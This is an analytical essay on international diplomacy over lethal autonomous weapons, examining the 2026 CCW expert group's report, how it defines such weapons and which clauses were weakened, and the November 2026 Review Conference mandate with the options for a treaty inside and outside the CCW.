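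The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had text removed in the last 15 hours of the talks, including the words "predictable and reliable" and human review of targets. Other evidence is consistent with this account but does not confirm every detail. On the Friday, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that three diplomats said opposition from the two countries had put agreement in doubt. Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations. "Human review of targets" may refer to what Norway called human authorisation of material changes to "mission and target parameters".

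The last 15 hours began around Friday morning, when UNODA lists no formal session. That evening, the chair sent delegates back to a smaller room to finish the report. The public transcripts therefore do not record who asked for what. Russia and the United States had both sounded fairly content on Thursday, when Russia called the revised draft a step in the right direction that still needed some work and the United States described its remaining concerns as technical.

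Supporters of a treaty accepted a weaker text than they had said they would. Switzerland had called Thursday's draft a minimum, and Brazil had said that further dilution would be untenable, but both joined the consensus on a more diluted text a day later. The consensus rule probably explains this, since any of the objectors could have blocked the text. Supporters needed a text on which to base negotiations, while governments that see no need for new rules can accept a failed meeting, as in 2021, when the Group of Experts closed a round of talks with no substantive report.

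### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Delegates were proudest of paragraph 25, which defines the weapons, though diplomats prefer the word "characterizes". Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, quotes its main sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination is "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with loss of life, all without a human operator intervening.

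The words "capable of" settled an argument about which weapons a future instrument would cover. Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on what a system was designed for or mainly used for. Before the adoption, the chair recorded that the Group of Experts had considered such proposals and not adopted them. The choice matters for systems such as the Patriot, which is defensive but could still attack a friendly jet. Under a definition based on purpose, a government could argue that such a system falls outside the instrument. That argument is much harder to make under a definition based on capability.

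It also makes one problem of proof less serious. Outsiders could not tell which mode the Kargu-2 drones in Libya were in, but under paragraph 25 a drone with a working autonomous mode counts as an autonomous weapon whichever mode its crew chose. Someone would still have to show that the drone's software includes that mode. The chair's explanation leaves open whether a drone counts if it has all the necessary hardware and its owner could install the missing program overnight. On a narrow reading, it counts only once somebody installs the program, perhaps the day before an attack.

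The reference to loss of life was a compromise. South Korea wanted to mention lethal force in the main sentence because the group's mandate is about *lethal* systems. Panama objected in the United Nations session of 31 August that lethality has no basis in humanitarian law, which also protects civilians from injury and protects civilian objects. The final text puts loss of life in the main sentence, but the chair recorded on 4 September that "is capable of" applies to that phrase too. The text therefore covers a drone that could kill, even when its owner uses it to destroy an empty lorry, but presumably not a device that can only jam radios.

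A longer dispute concerned weapons that attack targets a person has already chosen. Under the first of the two sentences in sub-paragraph 25A, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human has only set the characteristics of its potential targets, but under the second, it does not count if a human has chosen the specific target or "specific group of targets".

Ireland told the 31 August session that the second sentence created a loophole. Brazil and Pakistan shared this concern. The longer a weapon is in the air and the further it travels, the less anyone can infer from the operator's earlier choice about what it will encounter. The ICRC, Bangladesh and others wanted the wording "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to pick each object in the group. Bangladesh feared that "specific group of targets" would let a machine choose individual objects within a broad category.

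The chair kept his wording but, in an explanation for the record, gave the critics much of what they wanted. He said a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction.

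The chair's explanation does not cover the passage of time between a commander's decision and the attack. In a hypothetical case, a commander sees eight military lorries on a video feed and sends a swarm of drones to destroy them. By the time the drones arrive 40 minutes later, two of the lorries have turned off and three civilian lorries have joined the road behind the others. The commander determined the group, so the swarm appears to fall outside the definition. But the drones now face nine lorries and must work out which six to attack. In practice they are choosing within a class of objects, which should bring the swarm back under the definition. Brazil had proposed tying the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack, which covers this case, and Ireland, Germany and New Zealand were among those that showed interest.

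Because the swarm falls outside the definition, none of the report's extra measures on testing, control and understanding apply to it. Its attacks could still be unlawful, since humanitarian law applies to every weapon.

The legal weight of the explanation is uncertain. Colombia and Ireland later treated it as part of what delegates had agreed, and no delegation objected when the chair invited comments. But it is still a statement by a chair whose mandate has ended, and a government that dislikes the explanation can say it accepted only the paragraph.

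Sari's criticism is about networks. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which he takes to mean that a component is part of the weapon only if the weapon needs it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The chair said that the new wording, "operating together", means the same thing and that delegations would all read it the same way. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together far more loosely than components designed for one another. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and the nearest launcher may fire. The next attack may involve different machines, so nobody could say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

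He adds in EJIL: Talk! that "capable", read literally, might cover individual sensors and programs just because they could contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to review them under Article 36. This goes a little too far, since the main sentence requires the whole combination to be capable of an attack, and a weather station cannot select anything by itself. The point about shifting networks is stronger, but it can also support the looser wording, as Sari partly accepts when he says that the wide approach is not necessarily a flaw. That wording at least gives a reviewer grounds to examine a program that ranks targets for a group of drones, as well as the drones themselves.

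### Turkey's reservations and the chair's defence

The adopted text uses "must" in several places, but at least one government has said on the record that the word creates no new duties. On the last afternoon, Turkey listed several paragraphs, including those on prohibitions, legal reviews and accountability, and said that "must" in them only reflects duties each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the paragraph saying that states "must" carry out legal reviews does not oblige it to review the Kargu-2 or any other weapon. Turkey also denied that accepting the wording amounted to recognising customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

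Turkey took the same approach to the human role, telling the United Nations session that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The point about constant control is uncontroversial, since even the ICRC does not ask for it for every weapon. But if the references create no new legal standard, they lose most of the effect their supporters hoped for. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

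This was candid but not very unusual. The chair had already adjusted several paragraphs on 3 September to reflect differences in national obligations, and the draft on legal reviews made "must" depend on each state's duties under international law. The December draft had used "should" for all states. The newer wording sounds firmer but imposes nothing new on a country that has no such duty, whereas the older wording recommended reviews to every state.

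Austria told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations and that important paragraphs had been deleted, although it also called the agreement on core elements no minor feat. The ICRC said the report mostly restates general rules and does not turn them into guidance for the people who develop and use these weapons. It called this "a missed opportunity" but not a dead end.

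In den Bosch defended the result as "monumental". He said that no delegation got the text it preferred, because consensus requires everyone to make concessions, and that the missing parts were neither a loss nor the end of the work. His praise is fair as a judgement on the diplomacy, since governments had argued about the definition for a decade and the Group of Experts now has one that the major military powers accept. It is harder to defend as a description of the text, because in the last days delegates gave up most of the wording that could have changed what an engineer or a commander does.

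### Prediction, surroundings and distinction

Even the December draft used binding-sounding words sparingly. It applied the phrase "it is prohibited" to attacks on civilians, weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Nearly all the practical measures were things that states "should" do.

The agreed text weakened the provisions on predictability more than any others. It dropped the ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects, the only clause that addressed the problem as a prohibition. It still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but a manufacturer might claim to meet this requirement with a summary of test results, even if nobody could explain why the software selects one object over another. The general ban on indiscriminate weapons still applies, so dropping the clause did not make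 unpredictable weapons lawful. Panama told the United Nations meeting that nobody may interpret the report in a way that conflicts with existing prohibitions. But a government that fields an unpredictable weapon can now point out that delegates considered an explicit ban and left it out.

The draft never had much binding language on surroundings. Limits on the area, the duration and the types of target were recommendations in December and probably still are. They were among the most useful parts of the draft, because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date quickly. Losing the restriction on changing mission parameters weakens them. For example, a commander might confine a drone to 25 square kilometres of desert for 30 minutes. If the drone has found nothing after 25 minutes and its software may extend the search to the next town, the commander's check of the desert is no use there.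 Turkey's concern about navigation and self-protection was legitimate, since a drone must be able to fly around an air-defence battery, but the draft already allowed for that by restricting only significant changes.

The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants kept the strongest wording, probably because every state already accepts it. The December draft prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is unlawful with any weapon, and in September delegates discussed only how to phrase this. The prohibition covers deliberate attacks but does little to prevent the error people actually fear, in which a classifier mistakes a delivery van for a rocket launcher. The draft also contained no ban on targeting people, although the ICRC had requested one in August.

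A text could do most to prevent mistaken identity through its rules on testing, but the wording of those rules became looser. In the United Nations session of 2 September, Australia and Mexico asked the chair to put "realistic" back into the clause on simulations. The Utrecht speaker warned that without the word "variable", the clause would allow tests in a narrow range of environments that do not match the weapon's actual use. Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because other kinds of evidence might be enough. The Utrecht speaker's concern is weightier, because a weapon that does well on a quiet range may still do great harm in a crowded district. France later listed the technical characteristics of tests among the matters that still needed expert work.

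Switzerland, Norway and the ICRC want to restore the clauses removed in September when states negotiate an instrument. Norway told the preparatory meeting that governments had only needed a starting point, and that negotiators could settle the outstanding issues during those negotiations. But any negotiation under the CCW would follow the same consensus rule, so the delegations that had the clauses removed could object to them again.

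## The Review Conference of November 2026 and the dispute over a treaty

The September report left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A clear majority of governments wanted the conference to order negotiations on a binding protocol. After five days and most of a night, the parties told the Group of Experts to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

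Supporters of a treaty had two draft mandates to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the conference's outcome. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a longer schedule in his draft of 23 October, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The Group of Experts had needed the same total, 30 days, to agree on its elements.

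### The objection to observers

On the opening Monday, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers are organisations, such as the European Union and campaign groups, that attend without being parties to the convention. Russia had made the same objection the previous Thursday and Friday at two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and explosive remnants of war, and both ended without an agenda.

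Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Under the proposal, the slot would end if any party reported a breach. Russia's grievance was that the EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. In September, Russia had told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the rules of procedure give non-governmental bodies no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions.

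Russia had a point about the EU, since all 27 of its members are parties and can condemn the war themselves. But the restriction Russia wanted would have let one government silence every observer, which Ireland called "a prospective veto" over what observers say. It would also have made the technical discussion worse, because a suggestion like September's proposal for operational logs is of little use hours after delegates have finished discussing the clause.

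### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By Tuesday delegations were discussing the mandate. Most backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted it within a year. The drafting then moved to closed meetings. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based partly on what delegates said in the corridors, and the table follows it.

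| When | What the Group of Experts would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements" |
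| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Supporters of a treaty had given up what mattered most, the presumption of a protocol, before anyone changed the verb. The group could then fulfil its mandate with a voluntary code. The reference to prohibitions and restrictions would at least have obliged it to propose forbidding something, but without those words a list of good practices would be enough.

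Thursday's draft also included a heavily qualified statement that the instrument's purpose was mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Clarifying the law could usefully settle whether a commander must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, the point that delegates dropped in September. But a limit on how long a weapon may search, for example, would be hard to present as codification.

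Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline and writes that both countries gradually weakened the text earlier in the week, but he attributes the last objections only to Russia.

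The word "elaborate" weakens the Geneva mandate less than the reaction to it suggests. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. That committee, however, knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The word "instrument" weakens the Geneva mandate more, because it leaves open whether the result will be a convention.

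Even the word "instrument" once led to a protocol. In December 2002 the CCW's parties told an earlier group of experts to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and within a year they had adopted Protocol V. But governments broadly agreed on that problem because unexploded shells were already killing people in many countries.

### What the group may do until 2028

Jurist reports that the Group of Experts is to meet during 2027 and 2028 to draft provisions and recommend either a protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party can also block that decision.

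Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that people might see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There was some progress, because the group is now to draft the instrument itself. Its 2023 mandate, which the United Nations (2025) reprinted in a meeting report, was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument".

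Any treaty is years from taking effect, even if all goes well. The protocol on blinding lasers took about two years and nine months from adoption to entry into force. If the parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2028 and ratified it at the same pace, it would take effect around August 2031. Armies could replace the software in their drones many times before then.

### Governments that want to wait

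Russia opposes preventive restrictions because it sees no convincing argument for them. It told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the Group of Experts should remain "a forum for discussions". It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but would let each state decide the forms and methods of that control.

Asking for evidence before banning a weapon is reasonable, but Russia applies this standard unevenly. It counts the expected humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons in their favour, though these are forecasts, as the harms are. Russia also holds some of the evidence it asks for. The best-documented civilian deaths so far, in Zaporizhzhia, involved a Russian drone, and Russian records could confirm or refute the Ukrainian account.

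The United States made a more detailed case for taking time. In September it told the preparatory meeting that the group had not had enough time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons or when states should review modified ones. It asked for several years, more sessions a year and subgroups on specific legal and technical questions. It also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they carry out their legal obligations. In November it favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist.

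On this view, experts and experience will reduce uncertainty. That is partly true, and subgroups of engineers could usefully settle what a test report should contain. But nobody can test a weapon against a countermeasure that an enemy has yet to invent. Much of the experience would also come from using the weapons, so armies would come to depend on them while diplomats were still learning. An exchange of information would help most if it included test results and strikes that went wrong, but the Pentagon currently classifies even the details of its senior reviews.

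India also wanted time for deliberation. It told the same meeting that rules should keep pace with the technology without stigmatising it, and proposed that governments compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. The proposal is modest, but it would produce information that the Geneva talks lack, particularly if governments had to explain how they limit the area and duration of an attack.

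China said much less. It supports the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and wanted a mutually acceptable mandate. Those positions are compatible with a protocol, a voluntary code or further talks. Because Russia and the United States objected openly, China did not have to reveal how strict a text it would accept.

### Britain, France, Germany and Singapore

Several governments with advanced armed forces neither opposed negotiations outright nor insisted on them. Britain wanted a mandate that would preserve September's consensus and draw on legal, military and technical expertise. It did not mention negotiations or a binding text in its statement to the United Nations meeting. France went further, saying the mandate "could be" one for negotiations, but France was ready to work towards something else if others disagreed. Germany spoke of "advancing and deepening" work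 on a meaningful instrument.

France's position comes closest to a way of regulating under uncertainty. France wanted experts to keep working on the questions left open in September, such as tests and changes to mission parameters, but did not think negotiations had to wait until they finished. Negotiators could then adopt the rules that are already clear and leave gaps for the rest. However, a government that dislikes the clear rules can always object that the set is incomplete.

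Singapore argued that a binding treaty would be premature, and that it would have little effect if the states most able to develop and operate autonomous weapons did not join. These two objections have different remedies. More research will help if too little is known about the weapons, but it probably won't help if Russia and the United States do not want to be bound, because neither has said what evidence would change its position.

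### Governments that want to act first

Austria told the September meeting that rapid advances "leave us no more time to dwell" and that another mandate to deliberate would not settle the issues that had divided the group in its last week. Austria was probably right, since delegates had discussed predictability for years and the final objections came within hours. It also feared "a myriad of national approaches", with each government interpreting the law in its own way.

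Mexico wanted the law to develop as fast as the technology. New Zealand thought negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements themselves, and favoured a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Brazil said that only prolonging the talks was unacceptable. Panama proposed that if the conference only prolonged them, the group should meet for at most five days. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. A similar idea came up again on the Friday night, in the form of an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions.

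These governments treat uncertainty as a reason to act, because they expect restrictions to become harder to agree on once armies rely on the weapons. However, an early rule may be wrong, and the parties would need consensus again to correct it. This is a serious objection to a detailed technical standard, which could soon be out of date. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to limit where and how long a weapon operates, because a commander's knowledge of an area becomes outdated whatever software the weapon uses.

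After the conference, the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", according to Jurist. Like Russia, the ICRC relies on a burden of proof, but it places that burden on the weapon's user. If a commander cannot foresee what a weapon will strike, the ICRC thinks the commander should not launch it, whether or not anyone has shown that such weapons cause more harm than soldiers do. This is close to what the law already expects of an attacker. Russia's standard is a more natural fit for deciding whether to write a new treaty. In much of the Geneva debate, one side applies the ICRC's standard to whether a treaty is needed, while the other applies Russia's standard to whether a commander may use a weapon.

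### What the counts measure

Campaigners and journalists cite several figures for the support a treaty enjoys. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 42 | Countries that joined a statement in September 2025 calling the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations |
| More than 70, including 66 CCW parties | Countries ready by August 2026 to negotiate on that basis |
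| 98 | Countries recorded at the midpoint of the Review Conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one |
| 130 | Countries worldwide that had signalled support for a new treaty by October 2026 |
| 163 | Votes in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on "an instrument" |

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that Brazil read out the statement of the 42 countries. The increase from 42 to more than 70 within a year is the clearest evidence that positions are shifting, because those countries endorsed a particular text. The 130 countries must include some outside the CCW, since it has only 128 parties, and those countries have no say in its decisions.

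The count of 98 states comes from monitoring by the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes all of them as supporters, whereas Jurist's wording includes countries that are only open to negotiations. A country may be open to talks and still reject most of what campaigners want. Even so, if all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members.

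The vote on 29 October is the only formal one in the table. In the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five voted against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained. The resolution did not specify a binding instrument, so a government that prefers guidelines could vote for it. The Assembly also cannot instruct the CCW, and a government that expects Russia to block negotiations risks little by voting for them.

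The full Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The majority has stayed about the same size, but the resolutions have asked for more. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one arranged informal consultations in New York. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the call for negotiations in 2026.

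Polls also show public support. In one survey, 94% of British respondents favoured a treaty to control AI weapons, but the survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. Respondents did not have to choose between a strict treaty that Russia would ignore and a weak one that it might sign.

### Why the least willing party decides

Under the consensus rule, the outcome depends on whichever government would mind failure least, rather than on governments somewhere in the middle, as it would in a majority vote. If the conference had agreed on nothing, the Group of Experts would have had no mandate, and supporters of a treaty would have lost the forum where they had worked for a decade. Russia, which considers existing law sufficient, would have lost much less. It could therefore reject one draft after another while the majority made concessions.

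Russia had one reason to compromise, which was that the majority might have taken the subject elsewhere if the CCW had failed completely. Russia had called such a move counterproductive in September, and this probably helps explain why the night ended with a weak mandate rather than none. However, supporters of a treaty weakened their own threat to move the talks. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate, but in the same statement it cautioned against taking the talks outside the convention. Brazil called the CCW the best path, although it added that a treaty could not wait indefinitely.

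Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Many other bodies can settle a dispute over the agenda by vote, but in the CCW a dispute about the EU's speaking time could have used up the whole week.

The rule also protects governments that want strict limits. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 countries objected, mostly because a treaty outside the CCW already banned nearly all cluster munitions, and the proposal failed. Supporters of a treaty could likewise reject a weak text on autonomous weapons in 2028, and they would have more reason to if they had an alternative by then.

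### Staying in the CCW

Panama raised a way to start negotiations without waiting for Russia. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol, and the UN secretary-general must call a conference if a majority of the parties agree. The convention has 128 parties, so a majority is 65. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the draft elements, one more than needed, but some of them might not support such an open challenge to Russia and the United States.

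Article 8 would not clearly remove the veto either. The conference would have to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and governments adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Supporters could use Article 8 to start negotiations, but opponents would have a strong legal argument for blocking the result. The main benefit would be that a government would have to block a finished protocol in public, whereas in November it only had to object to a verb in a closed meeting.

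The advantage of the ordinary route through the Group of Experts is that the main military powers are taking part. Even one firm duty accepted by Russia and the United States, such as limiting the area and duration of every attack, would probably protect more people than a comprehensive treaty without them. So far they have agreed to general principles but resisted clauses that would make them specific.

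### Moving to the General Assembly

The General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by majority vote. The closest precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

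If Russia blocked a nearly finished protocol in 2028, supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could take it to the UN General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did with theirs. The Arms Trade Treaty's text was still strong at that point. The Geneva text may already have lost its prohibitions, because delegates will have spent two years making it acceptable to every party. The Assembly would then have to restore them, and governments that had accepted the weaker wording might object.

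The General Assembly could instead start its own negotiations before then. Every UN member would take part, including the many that are not in the CCW. Their participation matters because armed groups and poorer countries can now buy the necessary parts cheaply. But the 163 votes for October's resolution do not show that a majority would support this, because the resolution asked for negotiations in the CCW. India, Japan and South Korea all insist that the subject belongs there.

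### A treaty without the main military powers

Before the conference, Grete Herlofson of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. In October 1996, months after the CCW had tightened its rules on mines without banning them, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to agree on one by the end of 1997, and they did. In 2007, after a CCW review conference had failed to agree on negotiations on cluster munitions, Norway began similar talks, which produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty.

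Such treaties can still influence countries that don't join. For three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines, although it never joined the ban. Governments that want strict rules can also write them without needing the least willing state to agree. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could restore September's lost clauses on predictability and include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people.

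Weapons treaties have limited influence on states that have not joined them. Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine, and both countries' armies have used cluster munitions. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. If governments will not give up a weapon as old as the mine while a hostile neighbour keeps it, they may be even less willing to give up autonomous drones, which can keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.

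Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions could also point to thousands of victims of weapons that anyone could recognise. Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise because outsiders can rarely tell whether a drone was operating autonomously.

A separate treaty would oblige its members to set limits and test their weapons against a common standard, and their experience would show which rules are practical. It would not bind Russia or the United States, whose programmes create much of the risk. States need not choose between a separate treaty and the CCW yet, although Løvold concludes that those serious about protecting people must now go outside the CCW. States could draft a strict treaty while the Geneva group works, and use the draft as a fallback and as a reason for Russia and the United States to offer more by 2028.
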